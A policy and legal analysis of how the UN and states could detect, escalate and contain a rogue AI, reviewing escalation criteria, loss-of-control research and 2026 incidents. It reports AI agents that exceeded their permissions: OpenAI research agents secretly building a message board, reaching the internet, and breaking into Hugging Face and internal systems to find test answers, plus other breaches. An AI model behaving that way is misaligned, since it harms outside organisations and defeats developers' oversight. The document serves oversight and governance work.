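There is no equivalent of an asteroid's impact probability for a rogue AI, so someone would have to judge, probably within hours, whether to trigger the authorised channel. Researchers have drafted sensible questions to guide that judgement, and at least one incident in 2026 would have justified an international warning. Timing is the bigger problem, because in most of the year's cases the outside world seems to have heard nothing until the event was over, and a channel that only the developer could trigger would have helped little.

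### Why a trigger can't wait for proof of harm

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) onto an unknown server. The developer can see that the weights were copied but not what the copy does next. If the copy later disrupts a hospital, staff will see the damage without knowing its source. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) call this problem detection asymmetry in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They argue that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it.

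They would therefore raise an international alarm before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and possibly permanent harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A system that has escaped its developer's control would normally meet all three conditions.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an action may do irreversible damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping other options open until more is known has value. Gomez and colleagues turn this into a rule for the first hours of an incident. They write D for the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). Officials can't know D on the first day, so under the rule they start with the highest value consistent with the first reports and lower it as evidence comes in.

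They would estimate D separately for four tasks: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the effects on society. If the developer can't regain control, D is 1 for the last two tasks, because nobody can restore a system they can't direct. Loss of control would therefore receive the most serious provisional rating even if the visible damage were small.

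False alarms limit this caution. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs F whether or not the danger is real, and that a prompt response prevents damage of L if it is. Responding makes sense when p × L is greater than F, where p is the probability that the danger is real. If the damage would be 1,000 times the cost of the response, a probability just above 0.1 per cent is enough. But officials who respond to many alarms at that probability will face about 999 false ones for every real one. They will soon stop answering, so the cost of a false alarm is F plus the damage from any real warning that is later ignored as a result.

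Gomez and colleagues recognise that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the process, while delay lets avoidable harm spread. One option is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. A suspicion can be enough to justify calling another government's duty officer, because the call disrupts very little. Switching off a data centre interrupts every customer who depends on it, so it should require much better evidence.

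OpenAI has adopted a strict rule of this kind for its own research. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule for a company interrupting its own experiment, but governments would hardly accept it for servers that also run their hospitals. They still need to agree on a rule beforehand, since Chatham House is surely right that complete improvisation would take too long in an AI crisis.

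### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues proposed the most detailed threshold in an April 2026 paper for the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a nonprofit. They reviewed the European Union's AI Act, the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, SB 53 (a Californian law on advanced AI), and incident rules from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They selected eight criteria from 27 candidate dimensions. Each had to matter to the decision, have a precedent in another framework, and be realistic for officials to assess during an incident.

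The criteria form a flow chart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means no international action is needed. An assessor first asks whether AI was a causal factor. If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in the process while others investigate. The assessor then checks whether the system falls within the framework's scope.

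Three triggers lead the assessor to escalate immediately. The first is that an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed their containment. The third is loss of control, which applies when the developer "lacks confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system or a network of agents.

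The word "confirmed" means that the trigger still applies if a developer thinks it can probably stop its system but hasn't checked. This makes the trigger broader than the strict definition of a rogue AI. That seems right for a warning, because a developer may need days to establish what its system has done, but it would be too broad for an order to shut down somebody else's servers.

An incident that meets none of the immediate triggers goes through the remaining criteria:

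- **Patterns.** The assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if one is recent enough, adds the harm together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for similar ways of deploying AI, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
- **Severity.** Harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale leads to escalation.
- **Spread.** Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or if the damage is irreversible.
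- **Permanent harm.** Damage confined to one country leads to escalation if it can't be undone and has consequences elsewhere.
- **Near misses.** A narrowly avoided severe incident leads to an alert if the same weakness could affect other developers or countries.

The short list of immediate triggers resembles the list of diseases that governments must always report under the International Health Regulations. Most other rules on serious incidents apply only after damage has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 generally counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

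They tested the flow chart on ten documented incidents and variations on each. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Those that qualified for escalation included state-backed hackers' use of Anthropic's coding agent to spy on infrastructure in several countries, and a Russian influence campaign that no single developer could have detected from its own data.

Only one of the ten cases concerned loss of control. An AI agent had offered code to a software project, and when the project's maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and published an abusive article about him. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the underlying model. The assessors followed the flow chart and arrived at an alert, but no developer had confirmed that it could stop the agent, so a literal reading of the loss-of-control trigger would have required immediate escalation. An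 alert was surely the better answer, because an abusive article doesn't warrant involving foreign ministers. But the assessors relied on common sense that isn't written into the trigger, and an official called at three in the morning might apply the text literally.

The framework is also inconsistent about military systems. Its stated scope excludes no field, but the test discarded reports of Israeli targeting software because of a military exclusion. Gomez and colleagues say this would otherwise have been the most severe case in the set, and suggest that such cases might be referred elsewhere. A UN channel would need a clear rule for them.

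They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might reach different results. They also think that better triggers would achieve little without agreed definitions and access to data. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a shorter account by Gomez and Machado, recommends working out who can observe what, and when, as each kind of incident develops.

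### What RAND and the Athens dialogues found missing

A year earlier, the research organisation RAND had described most of the weaknesses that those events exposed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were most useful. Detection depended on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Models might also behave differently during tests, and users could modify openly available models with hardly any oversight.

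They found that companies' safety frameworks were inconsistent on escalation and that no clear threshold existed for starting an emergency response. Without one, an AI might gain enough resources before anyone noticed to escape the usual containment measures. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition and detection criteria. Developers would write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, while governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raised concerns.

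Other researchers have tried to supply the missing signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, deception and manipulation. Manipulation here includes coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control. Such indicators can appear long before any damage, so they are useful for a warning. They are much weaker grounds for a shutdown, because models may show some of this behaviour in tests without ever escaping.

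A trigger could also depend on what a model can do. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that an emergency system include tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and safety measures planned in advance. It connects this proposal to work by TC260, a Chinese standards committee that has adopted a four-stage framework for AI emergencies. A capability threshold can take effect before anything goes wrong, but only if the test itself is safe to run, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of test.

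The Future Society collected views from a wider group at the annual Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. The closed session on incidents brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff from international organisations, national AI safety institutes and AI companies. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's paper, describes the findings as ideas that attracted notable support, rather than a consensus. Participants spoke anonymously, so it's hard to judge how widely the companies or governments shared any view.

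One of the group's main complaints was that incidents were detected late. Most came to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Many organisations had never tested their response plans, and staff might have forgotten their training or learned procedures that newer models had made obsolete. The group also noted that companies use powerful models internally before release and have no duty to document this use for outsiders, even though dangerous behaviour often appears at that stage first. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

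Participants disagreed about how early the law should intervene. Supporters of precaution argued that some harm is irreversible and that companies should identify plausible incidents before they deploy a system. Others thought such duties were speculative, burdensome and politically hard to sustain. Participants also disagreed about what counts as an incident. A definition based on damage leaves out near misses, but including every cause for concern may produce more reports than officials can handle.

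The Future Society recommends a compromise: mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. This has some appeal because punishing every disclosure would encourage companies to keep quiet. But the early signs of a loss of control would often fall into the voluntary category, so the developer would choose whether to tell anyone at the stage when a warning is most valuable.

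### Who would make the decision

Gomez and colleagues explicitly leave institutional responsibilities for others to settle, and describe their criteria as an aid to legitimate decision-makers. Their flow chart still implies a division of labour. Usually only the developer can say whether it has confirmed control of its model, while finding a pattern across companies would require a central body with data from several developers. The most urgent trigger therefore depends on information from the developer, even if somebody else formally declares the emergency.

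RAND's recommendations have a similar effect. Governments and developers would agree on the criteria, and developers would run the escalation procedures. The Athens recommendations give national governments a stronger role, with emergency powers, explicit activation thresholds and named leaders. The Future Society warns that uncertainty about who is in charge wastes critical time. It also says that AI safety institutes have the best technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators with those powers often lack the expertise.

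Under all these proposals, a company or a national authority would in practice decide whether to start the process. A UN body could then receive the warning and pass it on. Relying on others to start the process need not be a defect if the duty to warn is automatic. A developer that couldn't confirm control within a fixed time would have to issue a warning, and nobody at the UN would need to decide whether the facts were alarming enough.

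### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of 2026 began two months before the attack. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, agents had no internet access and were not allowed to communicate with each other. An agent still left a message for others in a shared software store on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May.

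Agents gradually turned the store into a message board where they exchanged discoveries. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw some of this activity and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but they didn't understand why it mattered, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

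The tests consisted of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they began to search for answers elsewhere. They decided that Hugging Face might have them, found login details that its users had accidentally exposed, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

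Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. One hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted permission. Most had already found the correct answers but wrongly believed that the grading system required more. The attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and on 20 July it linked the agents' activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day and acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containment before the two companies' security teams made contact.

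OpenAI did not know it was behind the attack until it contacted Hugging Face to have some login credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this detail from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It believes that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

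Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. Their brief covered the attack but excluded the warnings in May and the six days in which agents moved through OpenAI's own network. The excluded periods are at least as important for designing a channel, because an earlier warning could have prevented or shortened the incident.

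### How long the outside world waited

Other organisations besides Hugging Face were affected in 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was in the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in cases going back to April. Google confirmed around 19 September that it had a case from May. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during test runs in late July.

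A dash in the table means the date is unclear. The delays run from the event to the first known notice, except for Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself.

| Case | Date of event | When the developer knew | When the affected party or government knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | – | Public disclosure on 30 July | About three to four months for the earliest |
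| Google's case | May | – | Google's confirmation around 19 September | About 16 to 20 weeks |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July | Nine days from the first intrusion to OpenAI's discovery |
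| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | 25–28 July | – | Report on 4–5 August | 7 to 11 days |

These delays don't all mean the same thing. OpenAI may not have found the Australian episode until part of the delay had passed, and an affected organisation may have been told privately before a public statement. On 28 July OpenAI said its review was finding a few other accounts that its models had used, and that it would notify the owners of those services. The statement did not mention Medicare. Even if OpenAI discovered that episode only in late July, the Australian government waited about six more weeks.

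### Which thresholds the cases would have met

The attack on Hugging Face is the only one of the five incidents that arguably met the loss-of-control trigger. When the alert arrived on 19 July, agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company did not yet know where else they had been. Until OpenAI had stopped every run and checked the result, a cautious official could have said that it lacked confirmed control. Read literally, the trigger applied much earlier, since OpenAI could hardly confirm control over activity it hadn't understood, although nobody was asking then whether it had control.

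The attack would also have come to international attention in other ways. The agents took login details from Hugging Face servers in four regions and used accounts on several unrelated services. If investigators had confirmed harm in two countries, Gomez and colleagues' framework would have required escalation. At the least, it would have called for an alert, because other developers were running similar agents and might have had the same weakness. The severity scale alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because the agents took little private data.

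Anthropic's breaches also look like candidates for an alert, and for escalation if they caused confirmed harm in more than one country. The dates alone don't show whether Google's case and the British test runs called for an alert or no action. Both could still have mattered as part of a pattern if investigators had found the same behaviour behind all five cases, since each case fell within 90 days of the next. A central body that received prompt reports could have noticed by the end of June that several companies had a similar problem. Instead, Anthropic disclosed its cases a month later, and Google and Australia's government became involved in September.

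The Medicare episode shows a gap in the flow chart. An American company's agent was in an Australian government system, which most people would regard as an international matter. But if any harm was limited to Australia, had stopped spreading and was reversible, the incident would meet none of the tests for escalation. It might qualify for an alert as a near miss, but only if the likely consequences were severe enough. Gomez and colleagues do recommend planning for incidents that arise in one country and surface in another. A simpler rule would be to notify any government whose systems a foreign AI agent enters without permission, regardless of the damage.

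None of the five incidents was severe enough to meet Truby's definition of an AI emergency. The RAND report gives no threshold to test them against, because its main finding was that no clear one existed. The Athens proposals would require reports of severe incidents, which might include the Hugging Face attack but probably not a brief intrusion that did no damage.

None of the cases shows a system that nobody could stop. OpenAI began ending the relevant tests on the day of the alert, and later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access. The agents had used other companies' machines but depended on a model running in OpenAI's tests. Without that model, any code they left behind would be a security problem, but not an AI making decisions. None of the other four cases is known to have continued after anyone tried to end it.

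If the response time is counted from OpenAI's discovery, the company could act promptly and the Hugging Face agents were not a rogue AI. But it took eight days from the first break-in on 11 July to begin stopping them, and nearly eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI calls the episode a warning shot, which seems fair. The agents remained active because people didn't notice them or didn't pass on what they knew, and no shutdown attempt had yet tested whether a similar group would resist.

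As far as the dates show, the other four events were over before outsiders knew about them. A warning channel could still have spread the lessons, but there was nothing left to contain. The Hugging Face incident was different because the victim raised the alarm while the agents were still active elsewhere. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI's agents remained active inside OpenAI's own network for another three days. If Hugging Face could have used a channel to ask every major developer to check its own systems, OpenAI might have found the agents sooner. Victims as well as developers should therefore be able to trigger a response, and victims should not first have to prove which company's AI was responsible.

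## What could the United Nations lawfully order?

The Security Council could lawfully order every country to shut down servers running a rogue AI. No other part of the United Nations has that power, and each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block its use. The Secretary-General and the General Assembly can only warn, convene and recommend. Those powers may be enough when a government wants to help, because a state does not need UN permission to switch off machines on its own territory. A binding order matters when a government refuses, stalls or has no power under its own law to act.

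### From a threat to an order

Under the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation, somebody first has to bring the matter to the Security Council. Article 35 allows any member state to do this, and Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to raise anything that he thinks may threaten international peace. In the case of the California developer whose model is running on servers in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, the Brazilian government could write to the Council the same night. The Council could meet within hours, because each of its members must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times.

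Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring a matter to the Security Council but gives no power over what the Council decides. António Guterres invoked it on 6 December 2023 over the war in Gaza. The Council met, but on 8 December the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire.

Under Article 39, the Council must then find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, a UN guide to the Council's practice, describes this finding as a precondition for enforcement measures. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. In 1995 the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that the Council has wide discretion, limited by the Charter's purposes and principles. The Council has used that discretion for a famine and an epidemic as well as for wars, so it doesn't need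 to identify a hostile state or even a human culprit. An AI that was disabling hospitals in three countries would very probably qualify. It is less certain that a copy that had so far done no harm would qualify, although a threat concerns harm that may still be avoidable.

Before deciding on enforcement, the Council can call for provisional measures under Article 40 to stop a situation from getting worse. It did so on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, citing Articles 39 and 40 and demanding that Iraq withdraw. In an AI incident, the Council could call on the governments concerned to isolate suspect machines and preserve their logs while experts worked out what had happened. Provisional measures do not affect anyone's rights or claims, so Ireland could isolate a data centre without conceding that an Irish company had done anything wrong. That might reduce the kind of fear of blame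 that delayed the warning about Chernobyl. Lawyers disagree about whether a call under Article 40 is binding, but the Council can remove the doubt by writing "decides" instead of "calls upon".

Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, is the main legal basis for containment. It lists the "complete or partial interruption" of economic relations and of postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication". Those last words describe the internet well enough, although the drafters were thinking of embargoes against aggressors. The list is also open-ended, and the Yugoslav tribunal's judges relied on that when they upheld the Security Council's power to create the tribunal. The Council could therefore require all states to disconnect named machines, suspend the accounts that a rogue AI was using, and stop anyone from selling it more computing time. In 1990 the Council took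 four days to move from its first demand on Iraq to a trade embargo.

If the Council considers that such measures have failed or would fail, Article 42 allows it to use force. The UN has no army because member states never concluded the agreements that would have supplied one. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, as it did later in 1990 for Kuwait. The Council could lawfully authorise an attack on a data centre in a country that refused to disconnect it. But bombing is a poor way to contain software that may have copies elsewhere, and it could destroy the records showing where those copies are.

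Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 48 allows the Council to assign that task to only some of them, so it could direct an order only at countries with large data centres. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties, so a government could not refuse an order to disconnect a foreign company's servers because a trade agreement protected them.

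All these duties fall on states. A compute provider in Dublin could lawfully ignore a Council resolution until Irish or European Union law required it to act. The US United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president enforce Article 41 measures against anyone under American jurisdiction, and a British act of 1946 gives ministers a similar power. Other countries might have to pass a law first. Courts can also intervene, as the European Union's top court did in 2008 when it annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list. The court found that he had no fair chance to contest the freeze. A company that lost its servers because of a mistaken identification would have a similar complaint.

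Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters that are "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51). If the California developer's model had begun to evade controls but was still running only on the developer's own machines, the UN could discuss this and make recommendations, but the American government could reasonably call it a domestic matter. That argument would be much weaker once copies were running in Ireland and Brazil. The restriction is therefore strongest before the model escapes, when containment would be easiest.

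### What a veto would stop

Under Article 27, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention doesn't count as a veto, under a long practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. A country that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto an order about an American developer's model, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Since most of the leading developers are in these two countries, the governments with the most at stake would usually hold a veto. A veto is a real possibility. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes an American official telling the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized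 control and global governance of AI" by international bodies.

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as holding a meeting. In 1959 the Council treated the creation of a fact-finding subcommittee on Laos as procedural and created it despite the Soviet Union's vote against it. A majority might set up an inquiry into an AI incident over one permanent member's objection in the same way, but this would invite a long argument about what counts as procedure. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls a dedicated Council body on AI unrealistic unless the permanent members agree more than they do now. It recommends adapting existing tools and having the Council clarify how AI relates to a finding under Article 39.

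The Security Council should already have clarified at what point an escaped AI model becomes a threat to the peace. It first met on AI in July 2023, when, according to the Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence*, Guterres called for a global watchdog. On 31 December 2025, France, Greece, Denmark and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomes for recognising both the technology's potential and its risks. But a statement by four members isn't binding, and a duty officer couldn't use a general discussion of risk to judge when that point has been reached.

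If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can discuss the situation and recommend measures under Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the Charter, but it cannot order them. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. Article 12 requires the Assembly to wait while the Council is dealing with the same situation, though in practice it often doesn't. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure, the Assembly can convene an emergency session within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members has prevented the Council from acting.

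The Assembly's response to the invasion of Ukraine suggests how quickly it could act after a veto. Russia vetoed a Council resolution on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto. On 2 March the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5. At that pace, it could urge all states to disconnect a rogue AI about five days after a veto, though the AI would have had that time to spread. Governments that agreed would act under their own laws and could point to the Assembly's resolution if companies complained. A government that ignored the appeal would break no new obligation.

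### How far the Council has stretched its powers

Before 2001, the Security Council gave orders about particular conflicts and usually named the state that had to change its behaviour. That year it began to impose general duties on every country. Three resolutions since then indicate how it might treat a rogue AI and how long it might take to act.

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States. *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), a United Nations press release, records that the meeting lasted three minutes, from 10:50 p.m. to 10:53 p.m. The resolution applies to terrorism in general and has no end date. It orders all states to freeze terrorists' assets "without delay", deny them safe haven, and stop anyone on their territory from providing them with financial services. It also requires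 states to take steps to prevent attacks, including giving other states early warning. The Council set up a committee of all its members to monitor implementation and called on governments to report within 90 days.

A resolution on rogue AI could follow Security Council Resolution 1373 quite closely. It would require states to warn each other, deny the system computing resources, and make their companies comply. The Council is less likely to act as quickly as it did in September 2001. The United States, its most powerful member, had just been attacked and wanted the resolution, but after a loss of control it might be the developer's home country.

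Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to enforce controls on related materials and exports. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces it to a request by President George W. Bush in September 2003, about seven months before its adoption. The permanent members exchanged drafts from October and sent them to the rest of the Council only in March 2004. The Council held an open debate on 22 April and adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April.

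Early drafts had called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments where necessary. According to Datan, China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after that word was removed. The final text calls for "cooperative action" against illicit trafficking. The permanent members were willing to require domestic laws but could not agree to endorse intercepting shipments. A resolution on AI would probably meet the same resistance if it let one country intervene in another's data centres, and much less if it required each country to handle the data centres within its own borders.

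Resolution 1540 may already cover part of the problem. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" not acting under the lawful authority of a state. If a rogue AI tried to obtain a pathogen, a lawyer could argue that the AI was such an entity. But the drafters were clearly thinking of people and organisations, so it would be safer to argue that states must stop any laboratory or person from supplying the AI.

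Critics objected that both resolutions made law for countries that had never agreed to it. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) records Pakistan's view that a body of 15 states was unrepresentative and could not legislate for the world, although Pakistan voted for the resolution. The British representative replied that the resolution bound all member states. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, still rejects the claim that such resolutions have given the Council legislative powers. Other international lawyers accept that it has a limited power to make general rules in response to an urgent threat. Their reading fits the practice better, since both votes were unanimous and Datan reports fairly good participation in the reporting that resolution 1540 required. Datan also found lingering distrust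 of how the permanent members had negotiated the text, so consulting more widely on AI would be worth some delay if it happened before an emergency.

The Ebola resolution is the closest precedent for a danger that nobody intended. WHO officially learned of the outbreak in March 2014 and declared an international emergency in August (Burci and Quirin, 2014, *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*). On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which found that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The Council acted six months after WHO learned of the outbreak and 41 days after WHO declared the emergency.

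The Council had never before called a disease outbreak in itself a threat of this kind. Yet it placed the finding in the preamble, ordered nothing under Chapter VII, and urged states to follow WHO's recommendations. Burci and Quirin, who were lawyers at WHO, doubted that enforcement would have had much practical value, because there was no particular target. Enforcement against a rogue AI could target machines and accounts that somebody owns, so this reason for restraint would be weaker.

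Agreement was much harder to reach over COVID-19. WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the Council did not adopt a resolution on it until 1 July, because the United States and China had argued for months over whether to mention WHO. A dispute that had little to do with containment could similarly delay the Council's response to a rogue AI.

The Security Council would do better to settle the general duties before an incident. Resolution 1540 did this for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by declaring their spread a threat to the peace, and a standing resolution could do the same for AI systems that escape their developers' control. It would require every state to keep a point of contact, pass on warnings and isolate machines after an agreed trigger. A permanent member could veto the resolution, but could not veto the duties once they were in force.

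The Council has already created a trigger that works without a further vote. In 2015 it lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran on the condition that they would return 30 days after a formal complaint from a party to the nuclear deal, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. If a resolution on AI used the same design, a permanent member could use its veto to keep containment measures in place, but not to block them. But the Iranian arrangement restored a known set of sanctions on one country, and Washington and Beijing would be much more reluctant to give up control over what happens to their own companies.

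### The general law that Truby invokes

Some duties apply to states without a UN vote. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, Truby bases his case for coordinated action on due diligence, the prevention of transboundary harm, and the protection of life. These principles give good support for a duty to warn but weaker support for a single channel, since a state could satisfy all of them by contacting its neighbours directly.

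The leading case on the duty to warn is *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and dozens of sailors died. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them. No state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A government that knew a rogue AI was attacking foreign hospitals from a data centre on its territory would be in a similar position, whoever had built the AI.

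Due diligence means making a reasonable effort. Harm alone doesn't put a state in breach, and what the state must do depends on its means and the size of the risk. This standard suits a danger that no government can reliably prevent, but it leaves a lot of room for dispute afterwards about whether a state did enough. States also disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks. France and the Netherlands treat it as binding, but Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule.

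The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out fuller rules in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm across a border, including those with a low probability of disaster. States should authorise such activities in advance, assess the risk, and prepare contingency plans with the countries that might be harmed. Under Article 17, the country where an emergency arises must notify the states likely to be affected "without delay" and by the fastest means it has, and give them all relevant information available.

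In the Californian case, Article 17 would have the United States warn Ireland, Singapore and Brazil as soon as it learned where the copies were. The United States would also need to consider countries the AI could reach next. A common channel would be useful because the list of states likely to be affected may include almost every country.

These rules have three serious gaps. The General Assembly has never turned the articles into a treaty, and it's uncertain how many already bind states as customary law. The articles apply only to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences", such as a flood or a chemical leak. A power cut caused by an AI might count, but stolen data or a disrupted payment system probably wouldn't. Article 14 also lets the country of origin withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith. A description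 of a leading developer's model could easily fall under both exceptions.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, obliges its parties to protect the right to life. In 2018 the committee that monitors the covenant concluded that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats from private companies. It also recommended contingency plans for disasters, including massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. The committee's interpretations carry weight but are not binding, and China has signed but not ratified the covenant. States owe this duty mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, so it is a better argument for national preparation than for obeying an international coordinator.

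### Could a state act alone against servers abroad?

Suppose that Brazil disconnects its copies of the AI, but other copies in a fourth country keep attacking Brazilian hospitals, and that country's government doesn't answer. If the government consented, Brazil could help remove them. If it doesn't consent, *Corfu Channel* counts against Brazil as well as for it. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, claiming it was securing evidence. The court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. A country's failure to give a warning doesn't entitle others to enter its territory and deal with the danger themselves.

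A state can sometimes excuse a breach by pleading necessity. The Commission's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, require that the act be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and that it not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. No state can use the plea to excuse aggression, and a state that contributed to the emergency can't use it. Brazil might meet these conditions if it remotely deleted one program that was shutting down intensive care units. The United States would have more difficulty if poor American supervision had helped the AI to escape. An authorised channel would also make the plea harder to use, because a state that hadn't tried the channel could hardly claim it had no other way.

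Britain's response to the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is a helpful comparison. The Liberian-registered tanker ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and began to spill oil. After salvage failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state objected. The Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. But the wreck lay in international waters, so Britain did not enter another country's territory. And rather than rely on necessity in future, governments adopted a treaty in 1969 that sets out when a coastal state may intervene against such a ship.

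The threshold for self-defence is higher. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed. States must report their actions to the Council immediately. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. Many governments accept that a cyber operation could qualify if it killed people or destroyed property on the scale of a conventional attack. An AI that was only copying itself or stealing money would fall far below that threshold.

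It is also unclear whether an attack with no state behind it can justify self-defence. The International Court of Justice has doubted this, but since 2001 the United States and several allies have claimed self-defence against armed groups on the territory of states that were unwilling or unable to stop them. Applying that disputed argument to a rogue AI would stretch it further, since the AI might have no human members and no hostile purpose. Even if the argument succeeded, force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and bombing a data centre would not be necessary if its owner could shut it down.

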